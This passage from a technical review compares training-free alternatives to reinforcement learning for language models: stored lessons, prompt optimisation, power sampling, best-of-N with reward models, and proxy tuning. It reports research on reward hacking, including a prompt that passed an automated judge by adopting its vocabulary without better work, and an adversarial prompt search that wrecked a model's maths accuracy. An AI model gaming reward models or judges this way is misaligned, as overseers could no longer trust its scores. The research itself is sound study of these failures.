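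Results on web research were also uneven. With lessons from 100 practice questions, DeepSeek's accuracy on WebWalkerQA, a test of finding answers by navigating websites, rose from 63.2% to 67.8%. The accuracy of QwQ, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, fell from 27.5% to 25.5%. QwQ was tested on only 51 questions, so the fall was one question, and its pass@3 rose by the same amount. The lessons did not help QwQ overall, but this is weak evidence that they harmed it. Cai and colleagues suggest that a model must be fairly capable to benefit from its own lessons.

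### Do stored lessons preserve generalisation?

Cai and colleagues argue that RL narrows a model, while freezing its weights preserves its ability to generalise. Their best evidence is ReTool, the maths-trained model in the table, which scored 18.3% on WebWalkerQA, compared with 31.9% for its parent. RL therefore doesn't always protect other abilities as well as it did in the controlled experiments on forgetting, although those used GRPO and ReTool used PPO, a related RL algorithm.

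Their other example is less convincing. MiroThinker, a version of Qwen3 (32 billion weights) that its developers trained for web research, scored 43.5% on AIME 2024, well below ReTool's 67.0%, but ReTool was trained on maths. Qwen3 without the web training scored 29.1% in the same paper, so that training may not have harmed the model's maths, although the two models may have run with different reasoning settings.

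DeepSeek did well in both subjects, scoring 82.7% on AIME 2024 and 67.8% on the web task, but it used a separate library of lessons for each. A developer could do much the same with RL by using ReTool for maths and the model it was trained from for everything else. Swapping a page of text is easier than swapping a model, but that doesn't mean the lessons generalise better. A fair test would leave the maths lessons in the prompt while the model researched the web, and Cai and colleagues didn't report one.

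A smaller experiment suggests that text written for one task can cause errors in another. In *Reinforced Agent*, Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026) used one model to review another's tool calls, the commands an agent uses to operate other software. They tuned the reviewer's prompt by hand for a benchmark of single commands, instructing the reviewer to treat a command with no accompanying message as a complete answer. The same prompt caused errors on a benchmark of longer conversations, where the agent often has to reply to a customer as well.

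### What happens as the text grows?

After many rounds of learning, a prompt can become very long, and the model that maintains it may cut something important. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, call this context collapse. In one case, a model using an earlier method had built up 18,282 tokens of notes and had an accuracy of 66.7%. At the next step it rewrote the notes in 122 tokens, and its accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved with no notes.

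The ACE method stores each lesson as a separate item in a list. A generator attempts the tasks, a reflector draws lessons from the results and a curator proposes small edits to the list. The same language model can play all three roles. Ordinary code merges the edits, so the model never rewrites the whole list. ACE also counts how often each item has helped or misled the generator. On AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps such as email, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.4%, compared with 46.4% for GEPA.

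ACE needs a reliable way to tell good attempts from bad ones. On AppWorld, it could learn from whether the agent's code ran properly, and it still averaged 57.2% without correct answers. FiNER, a test of labelling financial documents, had no such signal. Accuracy there fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when ACE updated its list during the test without access to correct answers, but rose to 76.7% when it had them.

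*Reflective Context Learning* (Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA and a simplified version of ACE on two newer models, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Across four test sets and both models, ACE beat the starting prompt in seven of eight comparisons, and GEPA beat it in five. But GEPA lowered GPT-5.4 Nano's score on the harder AppWorld tasks from 75.8% to 66.7%. ACE lowered the same model's accuracy at ranking answers by quality from 67.2% to 62.7%, possibly because rules suited to step-by-step tasks interfered with its judgement.

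They also found that learning in text has some of the same problems as training weights. It could cause forgetting, when a new rule overwrote a lesson that had worked, and a prompt could swing back and forth as each failure led to a different fix. Some remedies from weight training also work for text. When they had ACE compare successful and failed attempts at the same task, as Training-Free GRPO does, ACE beat the starting prompt in all eight comparisons and raised accuracy on the ranking task to 77.8%.

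There is less evidence about length itself. In Lumer and colleagues' main run, GEPA's best pair of prompts had grown from 1,069 words to 3,611, and two even longer versions scored worse. But the validation set had only 24 questions, so the decline could be due to chance. Ta and colleagues used GEPA to lengthen their reviewer's prompt from 358 tokens to 1,599, which improved results by 1.5 to 2.8 points.

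The content of the extra text probably matters more than its length. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to look for additions that would make a model do worse without contradicting the task. A few remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. The model usually ended with the placeholder from its formatting instructions instead of an answer. This was a deliberate search for a bad prompt, so ordinary additions should do far less damage.

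### Do optimised prompts overfit?

A program that sees the answers to practice questions can copy them into the prompt. GEPA's standard instructions partly encourage this by telling the model to record "niche and domain specific factual information" about the task. Lumer and colleagues used different topics for practice, validation and the final test to check whether such copying had distorted their results.

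The agent's score rose by 0.202 on the 24 validation questions but by only 0.079 on 500 test questions. Two repeat runs gave gains of 0.130 and 0.112 on the test questions. Nearly half of the winning prompt was practice questions with their answers, but these do not seem to explain the gap between the validation and test gains. The prompt raised the score on those same practice questions by only 0.090, about as much as on new topics, so the copied answers added almost nothing. The useful part of the prompt seems to have been general advice, such as giving each claim its own source and checking that the page supports it.

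The gap more likely came from choosing the best of several prompts on a small, noisy test. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, give a rough formula for the gain to expect from luck alone:

false gain ≈ (σ/√n) × √(2 ln k)

Here k is the number of candidate prompts, n is the number of validation questions and σ is the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference between a candidate's score and the original prompt's. Suppose a program tests 20 candidates on 50 questions, with σ equal to 0.24, and no candidate is actually better than the original. The best-scoring candidate will still appear to gain about 0.083, or 8.3 points. This is only a rough estimate, because the formula treats the candidates as independent and they aren't.

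Those numbers come from one of their own experiments with SkillOpt, a program that edits a document of advice and keeps only the edits that raise the validation score. SkillOpt appeared to improve DeepSeek V4 Flash's maths score by 6.0 points, but luck alone could explain a larger gain, and the score on new questions rose by only 0.4 points. On HotpotQA, it raised a Qwen3.8 model's validation score from 0.620 to 0.776 but lowered its score on new questions by about 3 points.

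GEPA's results were better in maths. It raised accuracy on new questions from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8 (27 billion weights) and from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Qwen got more of the maths right, while DeepSeek improved mainly by finishing its answers and putting them in the expected form. GEPA didn't help either model on HotpotQA, although it had raised scores there by 20 points in the original study. This is probably because Giummarra and colleagues gave the models the relevant paragraphs mixed with some irrelevant ones, so the models didn't have to write search queries, which a better prompt could have improved.

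### Do the prompts work with other models?

Developers may want to reuse their prompts when a newer model comes out. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed with GPT-4.1 Mini itself. About half of the 9-point gain came from HotpotQA, and the gain on the two maths tasks was small.

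Later results are mixed. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports an average loss of 1.4% when prompts were moved between models on a test of whether one statement follows from another. In *APO-DD* (2026), where the task was to separate the conversations in a group chat, some prompts developed with a Qwen3.5 model made a Gemma 4 model do worse than the starting prompt did, while others helped. A prompt may not help even the model it was developed for. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) used six programs to try to improve eight models' prompts for solving chess puzzles. Results improved, stayed the same or got worse, depending on the program and the model.

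Prompts may transfer better between related models. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) searched for sets of ten prompts that make a model's writing more varied. A set developed with a Qwen3 model of 1.7 billion weights also increased variety and novelty in two Qwen3 models with 30 and 32 billion weights. Prompts developed with Llama or Mistral models gave the small Qwen3 model about two-thirds of the gain in variety and four-fifths of the gain in novelty that it got from its own prompts.

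These differences make sense if a prompt contains two kinds of advice. An explanation of how a second search should differ from the first is useful to almost any model, but a correction for one model's habits may be irrelevant or misleading to another. *Surrogate Fidelity* attributes the poor transfer in its results to the second kind. A developer who changes models should therefore retest old prompts, and may need to repeat the search for a good prompt.

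### Using prompts to help reinforcement learning

Developers can combine better prompts with RL. In GRPO, a model learns nothing from a question if all its attempts get the same score, which often happens when the question is too hard. A better prompt can help the model succeed occasionally, so that the scores differ. *P^2O* (2026) uses GEPA to find such prompts during training, then trains the model to reason in the same way without them. This gave higher accuracy on validation questions than GRPO alone, and the number of questions that the model could never solve fell steadily during training.

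## Can a different sampling method match reinforcement learning?

A different sampling method can recover most of the gain from modest reinforcement learning (RL) on moderately hard maths problems, but little or none of it on harder competition problems. The best-studied method is power sampling, which favours answers that have a high probability as a whole under the frozen model. Its answers are usually more varied than those of a model trained with RL. However, it takes many times more computation per answer than ordinary sampling, and simpler ways of picking probable answers often work almost as well.

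### The sharpening hypothesis

According to the sharpening hypothesis, reinforcement learning for reasoning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, and teaches it few new ones. If so, sampling differently from the original model should give much the same benefit.

The best-known evidence comes from Yue and colleagues (2025), who gave base models and their RL-trained versions many attempts at each problem. The RL-trained models had higher pass@1, but the base models caught up in pass@k as k grew. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern after training a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 base model with GRPO. The table shows the share of 120 AIME problems that each model solved at least once.

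| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

RL nearly doubled the chance of success on a single attempt, but its advantage was gone after 256 attempts. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so hundreds of attempts will include some lucky guesses, and luck helps the base model more because its answers vary more. Liu and colleagues (2025) also argue that RL can expand what a model can solve if training runs long enough.

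### What power sampling aims for

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested the hypothesis by sharpening a model's probabilities directly. They take the probability p(x) that the model gives to a complete answer x, raise it to a power α greater than 1, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

power probability of x = p(x)^α / sum of p(y)^α over all possible answers y

With α = 4, the paper's main setting, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Unlike a reward model, the formula does not measure the quality of an answer, so it can only help if the model's more probable answers are also more often correct.

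Lowering the temperature has a similar aim, but it sharpens each token separately and ignores what might follow. Suppose a model writes two-token answers using only the tokens a and b. It gives ab a probability of 0.45, ba 0.275, bb 0.275 and aa zero. With α = 2, the power distribution gives the two possible first tokens these weights:

a: 0² + 0.45² = 0.203

b: 0.275² + 0.275² = 0.151

The answer therefore starts with a 57% of the time. The matching temperature is 1/α, or 0.5, which squares the probabilities of the first tokens themselves:

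a: 0.45² = 0.203

b: 0.55² = 0.303

Now the answer starts with a only 40% of the time. Low temperature favours b because it is the likelier first token, even though ab is the likeliest complete answer. (Karan and Du use a similar example, but their probabilities add up to 0.9.)

*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model working out 2 + 2 guesses 60% of the time and plans 40% of the time. Its guesses are right 55% of the time and its planned answers 95%, so ordinary sampling gives the right answer 71% of the time. At a temperature of 0.25, the model guesses more often, and its accuracy rises only to about 74%. The power distribution with α = 4 favours planning, because planning usually leads to one very probable answer, and accuracy rises to 86%.

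### How the sampler works

Nobody can calculate the power distribution exactly for real answers, because the sum covers every possible text. But it is easy to calculate how much more probable one given text is than another. Karan and Du rely on this in their sampler, which uses a standard technique called the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25.
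2. The sampler picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The sampler accepts the new version with a probability that depends on how the two versions compare. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
4. After ten attempted rewrites, the model adds another block and the process repeats. Later rewrites can still reach back into earlier blocks.

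The probability of accepting a rewrite is:

min(1, [p(new)/p(old)]^α × [q(old)/q(new)])

Here q is the probability that the model would write that version when rewriting. The second ratio corrects for the model's existing tendency to propose probable text.

If the model in the two-token example rewrites whole answers at its normal temperature, q equals p. With α = 2, the sampler then always accepts a change from ba to ab, and accepts the reverse change with probability (0.275/0.45)² × (0.45/0.275), or 61%. Over many rewrites, ab appears 57% of the time, matching the power distribution. A long answer can take an enormous number of rewrites to reach the right proportions, so ten per block gives only an approximation.

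### The first results

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO on three small models. The next table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math, which has 7 billion weights. The GRPO training used only maths.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition-style maths) | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
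| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 87% of GRPO's gain over ordinary sampling, but lowering the temperature alone recovered 67% with no extra computation. Most of power sampling's improvement therefore came from avoiding unlikely tokens, and a smaller part came from looking ahead to complete answers.

Power sampling works the same way on any kind of question, so it may generalise better than maths training does, but its lead on HumanEval is uneven evidence for this. Its largest lead came with Phi-3.5-mini, where it scored 73.2% and the GRPO model scored only 13.4%. The GRPO model did worse than its parent, which scored 21.3%, so the gap reflects a poor RL result as much as the strength of power sampling. When Ji and colleagues tested DeepSeek-Math, the version trained with RL on maths scored 52.4% on HumanEval, ahead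 of 47.0% for Karan and Du's sampler.

The sampler generated about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH-500. The multiplier is roughly:

(rewrites per block × answer length) / (4 × block length) = (10 × 679) / (4 × 192) = 8.84

This multiple grows with the length of the answer, so at the same settings a 6,500-token answer would take about 85 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Longer blocks would reduce the number of tokens, but each new block would then need more rewrites. Karan and Du point out that power sampling uses about as much compute as one pass of GRPO training over the same number of questions. However, training is done once, while power sampling needs the extra compute every time someone asks a question.

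### Faster ways to sample

Ji and colleagues replaced the repeated rewriting with a form of lookahead. They proved that the power distribution gives each possible next token a weight of:

p(token)^α × sum of p(continuation)^α over everything that could follow it

Low temperature uses the first factor. The second measures whether the token leads to a few very probable continuations or many less probable ones. Their sampler estimates the second factor by generating eight short continuations for each of eight promising candidates. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math, it took 0.22 minutes per question, compared with 2.5 for Karan and Du's sampler, and was slightly more accurate, at 75.8%.

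The speed advantage may depend on the software. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, wrote their own version of the lookahead sampler and found that it took nearly twice as long as the others they tried.

Zhou and colleagues changed only where the rewrites begin. In a proof, the choice between induction and contradiction may take up a few tokens near the start, so a rewrite from a random position will rarely include it. Their sampler favours positions where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped. On MATH-500, restarting from the largest jumps gave different final answers 63% of the time, compared with 47% for the smallest. With Qwen2.5-Math, the sampler scored 79.0% on MATH-500, compared with 73.1% for random positions. On AIME 2026 it scored 13.1%, compared with 9.5%, but that test has only 30 problems, so the difference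 could be due to chance.

Another refinement is to vary α. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the best value differs between questions, because sharpening helps when the model scores its correct answers above its wrong ones. The method estimates whether it does by checking if answers that agree with one another also score higher. Adjusting α this way outperformed a fixed α across several models and datasets.

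### Do these methods need the power distribution?

The samplers may not get close to the power distribution, so their success doesn't show that it is a good target. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found that at practical compute budgets, the samplers mostly keep the most probable text they find. One sampler, Power-SMC, generates 64 partial answers in parallel and regularly discards the less promising ones. By the end, the remaining answers had only six distinct beginnings among them.

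Talwar and colleagues compared Power-SMC with a much cruder procedure, which generates 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. On MATH-500, the base version of Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) scored 70.0% with this procedure and 70.6% with Power-SMC, up from 63.1% at low temperature. Zhou and colleagues got a similar result when they compared their own sampler with best-of-N. They gave best-of-N at least as many tokens and chose the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. Qwen2.5-Math scored 75.7% this way on MATH-500, compared with 78.8% for their sampler and 48.6% for a single ordinary answer, so best-of-N delivered about 90% of their sampler's improvement.

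Talwar and colleagues trained LoRA adapters to imitate the power distribution, to test the effect of matching it more closely. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 did better with its adapter than with any sampler, scoring 78.4% on MATH-500 and 41.0% on GPQA Diamond. Phi-3.5-mini did worse on MATH-500 than it had with Power-SMC, and the base version of Qwen2.5 collapsed into very short answers.

The collapse follows from the formula, because every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than 1, which favours short answers. If one answer has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each and another has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, the short answer is about 430 times as probable, although each of its tokens is less probable. With α = 4, it becomes about 35 billion times as probable. Practical samplers avoid this problem largely because they don't reach their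 target distribution.

In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) reached the same conclusion by directly comparing sharpening with task rewards. They used the same RL method to reward a model either for correct answers or for answers to which the original model assigned a high probability. Rewarding correct answers raised the MATH-500 score of a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights from 58.3% to 66.9%. When they rewarded probable answers instead, the score rose to 63.5% but fell to 19.6% as training continued, even though the model kept earning more reward. When they removed the advantage of ending answers early, the model finished at 60.0%.

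*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) reports that sharpening can also make majority votes less accurate. Suppose a model can reach the correct answer through four solutions with a probability of 10% each, and a wrong answer through one solution with a probability of 30%. In ordinary samples, the correct answer wins the vote by 40% to 30%. Sharpening with α = 2 squares these probabilities, so the weights become 4 × 0.1² = 0.04 and 0.3² = 0.09, and the wrong answer wins. Voting without sharpening is a strong alternative when answers are easy to compare. By voting over 16 answers from Qwen2.5-Math, Ji and colleagues got 78.9% on MATH-500, slightly more than the GRPO model got with a single answer.

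### Harder problems and stronger RL

Zhang and colleagues trained their own RL models and compared them with Karan and Du's sampler, with an answer limit of 8,192 tokens. On MATH-500, power sampling scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than ordinary sampling but 9.6 to 10.9 points lower than RL. On AIME, it brought no consistent gain. Over all 120 problems, the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 base model averaged 10.9% with power sampling, 9.9% with ordinary sampling and 11.7% when it always chose the most probable token.

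The next table compares results from three groups of researchers. The last column is power sampling's gain over ordinary sampling as a share of RL's gain.

| Source | Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | RL | Share of RL's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karan and Du | Qwen2.5-Math (7 billion weights) | MATH-500 | 49.6% | 74.8% | 78.5% | 87% |
| Mittal and colleagues | Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | MATH-500 | 58.3% | 65.8% | 66.9% | 87% |
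| Mittal and colleagues | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | MATH-500 | 38.2% | 46.3% | 51.5% | 61% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3 (4 billion) | MATH-500 | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% | 18% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | MATH-500 | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% | 27% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3 (4 billion) | AIME 2024–25 | 9.8% | 11.7% | 23.0% | 14% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3 (8 billion) | AIME 2024–25 | 20.4% | 18.5% | 26.5% | None |
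| Mittal and colleagues | Qwen3 (4 billion), instruction-tuned | AIME 2024–25 | 28.6% | 26.0% | 36.6% | None |

Part of the disagreement on MATH-500 comes from different baselines. Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for ordinary sampling, which already provides some of the benefit of sharpening. If Karan and Du's results are measured from their own low-temperature score, power sampling recovered 61% of RL's gain, which is still far above 18%. The strength of the RL therefore probably matters too. Zhang and colleagues trained on a large set of maths problems for hundreds of steps, and their RL models improved by about 13 points even from the higher baseline.

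Solving AIME problems also seems to require the model to change its approach. On MATH-500, GRPO made the answers in Karan and Du's experiment only slightly longer, from 600 tokens to 671. On AIME, Zhang and colleagues' RL model wrote 6,504 tokens on average, twice as many as the base model. Favouring text to which the base model assigns high probability is unlikely to produce such a change. Power sampling increased the share of answers ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, perhaps because repeated text is very predictable, and the share with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%.

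Something in Mittal and colleagues' set-up may have put power sampling at a disadvantage on AIME. With α = 1, power sampling should be the same as ordinary sampling, yet it scored 22.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 29.5% for ordinary sampling. Zhang and colleagues' separate test makes it unlikely that this disadvantage explains the whole failure on AIME.

### Which of RL's choices matter?

To see what RL had changed, Zhang and colleagues ran the base and RL versions of the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model together on the same text, generating one token at a time. When both models gave the highest probability to the same next token, they sampled from the base model as usual. When the top tokens differed, they used the RL model's. The top tokens differed at only about 4% of positions, but using the RL model's choice there raised accuracy on the 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%. The RL model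 scored 19.3%, so this method recovered 90.5% of its gain over the base model.

The RL model usually began with "Alright, I have this problem", while the base model's openings varied. Making the base model start with "Alright", with no other change, raised its accuracy to 13.2%, achieving 35% of RL's gain. Like the opening sentences that change a model's reasoning language, this requires no extra computation at inference, though a developer would first need to find the right word.

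Later choices mattered more and were harder to imitate. The RL model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" at predetermined types of positions, its accuracy fell to 4.5%. Raising the logit of "Re", which the RL model also used when reconsidering, didn't help either. The base model also failed to choose the right words on its own, scoring 14.7% when it opened with "Alright" and used its own top choice wherever the two models disagreed.

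These results support part of the sharpening hypothesis. The base model wrote 96% of the tokens, so it could do most of the reasoning when the other 4% were chosen for it. But the useful choices were often tokens it didn't favour, and strengthening its existing preferences did not reproduce them. A simple classifier using only the base model's confidence could predict where RL had changed the probabilities most. Applying power sampling only at those positions still gave 9.8%, so the difficulty is in choosing the right tokens there.

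Four per cent of an average answer of about 6,200 tokens is roughly 250 borrowed tokens, and each one influences everything that follows. The method can't replace RL, because it needs the RL-trained model and runs both models at every step.

### What happens to diversity?

Power sampling generally keeps more variety than RL. When Ji and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 100 MATH-500 problems, 62.5% of the answers from their sampler were duplicates, compared with 83.3% for GRPO and 58.3% for low-temperature sampling. Karan and Du found that power sampling beat GRPO in pass@k on MATH-500 for every k above 1 and matched the base model when k was large.

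Power sampling can preserve variety without solving more problems. In Zhang and colleagues' test on MATH-500, a 4-billion-weight model solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once in eight attempts with power sampling, and 408 with ordinary sampling. Power sampling solved only two problems that ordinary sampling didn't. It mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

The strength of the sharpening, α, also matters. With Talwar and colleagues' LoRA adapters, pass@k fell as α increased, but with mild sharpening (α = 1.5) it was higher than the original model's when k was large. A developer who can check many attempts automatically may therefore want less sharpening than one who needs a single good answer.

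A model can get RL's improvement in accuracy while losing less variety. In 16 attempts at an AIME problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings, compared with 9.7 for the token-borrowing method and 3.2 for the RL model. With 256 attempts at each problem, token borrowing solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL model solved 61.4%. Token borrowing also solved more than the base model, which solved 61.6%, but that difference could be due to chance.

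## Can a frozen model be guided by a reward model or a fine-tuned model?

A frozen model can get much of the benefit of fine-tuning with help from a second model. This can be a reward model, which is trained to score answers, or a fine-tuned model whose probabilities or finished answers guide the frozen one. In the most direct test so far, guidance from a second model kept 92% of the gains from fine-tuning and reversed 94% of the forgetting. But choosing among many answers with a flawed reward model can make results worse, and small frozen models use a fine-tuned model's answers less effectively. These methods still require training the second model and running it alongside the frozen one.

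### What reinforcement learning aims for

When RL includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, it looks for the model π that maximises:

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

Here π₀ is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, note that this problem has an exact solution. For a question x, the ideal model gives each answer y a probability of:

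π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z

Here r is the reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The solution follows from rewriting the quantity to be maximised as β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*.

Suppose a chatbot answers in casual French 60% of the time, polite French 30% of the time and fully formal French 10% of the time, and a reward model gives these answers 0, 1 and 2 points. With β = 1, the ideal probabilities are 28%, 38% and 34%. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.5, they are 7%, 27% and 66%.

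The formula uses only the original model's probabilities and the rewards, so in principle a developer could sample from π* without changing any weights. Power sampling is the special case in which the reward is the log-probability of the answer. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that exact sampling is also impractical for other rewards. RL training and inference-time methods therefore both approximate π*.

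### Choosing the best of N answers

The simplest approximation is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. In the chatbot example, the best of four answers is casual 13% of the time, polite 53% and formal 34%.

Best-of-N can move the model's answers only a limited distance from the original distribution. Imagine ranking all the model's possible answers by reward on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, while the best of N falls at position u with density N × u^(N−1). The KL divergence between the two is:

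ln N − (N − 1)/N

The formula gives 1.84 for N = 16 and only 5.91 for N = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper limit. It is close to exact when the model rarely repeats an answer, but can be far too high otherwise. For example, if a model has only two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, however large N is.

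The limit applies to KL(new‖original). *RL's Razor* used the other direction, KL(original‖new), to predict forgetting. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a limit of N − 1 − ln N for that direction, or 12.2 for N = 16. But *RL's Razor* found the link with forgetting in models whose weights had changed, so it may not apply to best-of-N.

Most of the benefit comes from the first few answers. If the reward model compares the best of N answers with one new answer, the best of N wins at most N/(N + 1) of the time, because each of the N + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best. That limit is 80% for N = 4 and 94% for N = 16. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-N balanced reward and KL divergence better than RL did.

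Other methods come closer to π*. Soft best-of-N picks one of the N answers at random, giving higher-scoring answers a better chance. Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduced, always picks the top answer but varies N at random from question to question. They calculated that, for the same average reward, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence exceeds the ideal model's by less than 0.01.

A program can also apply the reward model before the answer is finished. According to Beirami and colleagues, choosing the best of several candidates after each block of tokens generally gives a similar balance to best-of-N while using about a tenth as many candidates. Pan and colleagues describe methods, such as ARGS and GenARM, that use predicted rewards to adjust the frozen model's choice of each token. These methods need access to the model's token probabilities, whereas best-of-N needs only finished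 answers.

### What happens when the reward model is wrong

A reward model is only an approximate measure of quality, and best-of-N searches for the answers it scores most highly, including those it scores too highly. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, 49% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 1% are wrong but have a feature, such as impressive formatting, that earns the highest score of all. Otherwise the reward model ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. Best-of-N returns a correct answer if none of the candidates has the misleading feature and at least one is correct, which has probability:

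0.99^N − 0.49^N

Accuracy rises from 50% for one answer to 93% for six, then falls to 85% for 16, 53% for 64 and less than 1% for 512, even though the reward keeps rising. Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recounts that Gao and colleagues (2023) measured it in both RL and best-of-N, and found that the gap between the reward and true quality grows predictably.

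That survey calls the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of inference-time methods, but Khalaf and colleagues also describe patterns in which quality only rises, only falls, or falls and then rises. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that best-of-N can get worse as N grows only if, somewhere in the ranking, answers with higher scores are worse on average than those with lower scores. Mistakes near the top of the ranking matter most, because with 64 candidates the winner comes from the highest-scoring 1% of the model's answers nearly half the time. A reward model can therefore look accurate on average and still choose badly.

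The distribution of errors also matters. If errors are independent of quality and follow a bell curve, very large errors are so rare that an extreme score is still strong evidence of a good answer, and quality keeps rising with N. If very large errors are more common, an extreme score is more likely to be a mistake, and quality eventually falls back to that of an ordinary answer.

### How often does this happen?

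Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found clear declines in accuracy when they chose among N answers, with N up to 512, from a 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model. To test a remedy, they trained a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal activations, then lowered the score of any answer whose activations it predicted poorly. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

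| How they chose the answer | Grade-school maths | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with the penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three tests, although the researchers trained the network only on grade-school maths. On the two harder tests, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward worked best, so using the reward model made the results worse. The accuracies on those tests are suspiciously low. With ordinary sampling from Llama 3.2 models of the same size, Mittal and colleagues got 38% on MATH-500 and Zhang and colleagues got 46%, so the grading may have missed many correct answers.

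Gui and colleagues found that serious failures were much rarer. They tested 13 reward models on five benchmarks, choosing among up to 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the answers that the reward model ranked in the top eighth were at least as accurate as the average answer. The other six combinations all involved writing code. With one reward model, Eurus, accuracy peaked when choosing between two answers and had fallen by 5.9 points when choosing among 32. With three others, any selection did harm, and accuracy fell by 7.6 to 17.1 points. One of those three has 340 billion weights, so even large reward models can make accuracy worse.

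They also had a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model write 256 answers to each question in two maths tests. None of four reward models caused a statistically clear decline when given both the question and the answer. Yu and colleagues used reward models of only about a billion weights and went up to 512 answers, which may explain why their results were worse. Both groups could be right, since a test with 32 or 256 answers can't rule out a decline with more answers.

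A developer with some correctly labelled answers can find where accuracy starts to fall and limit N accordingly. In the six coding cases, this raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with always using 32 answers, and a form of soft best-of-N did equally well. Soft selection is less reliable for models that control robots, where *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports only modest benefits and no single setting that suited every type of error. A developer can also sample from the original model's answers that score above a reward threshold, without favouring the highest scores. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) offers a theoretical guarantee for a method based on this idea.

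Freezing the weights doesn't prevent reward hacking, which can also affect prompts. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a revised prompt that raised the share of explanations passing an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision had added the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

### Borrowing the effect of fine-tuning from a small model

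Proxy tuning uses a small fine-tuned model in place of a reward model. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, fine-tune a small model, measure how this changes its logits, and add the change to the logits of a large frozen model at every token:

new logit = large model + (small tuned model − small untuned model)

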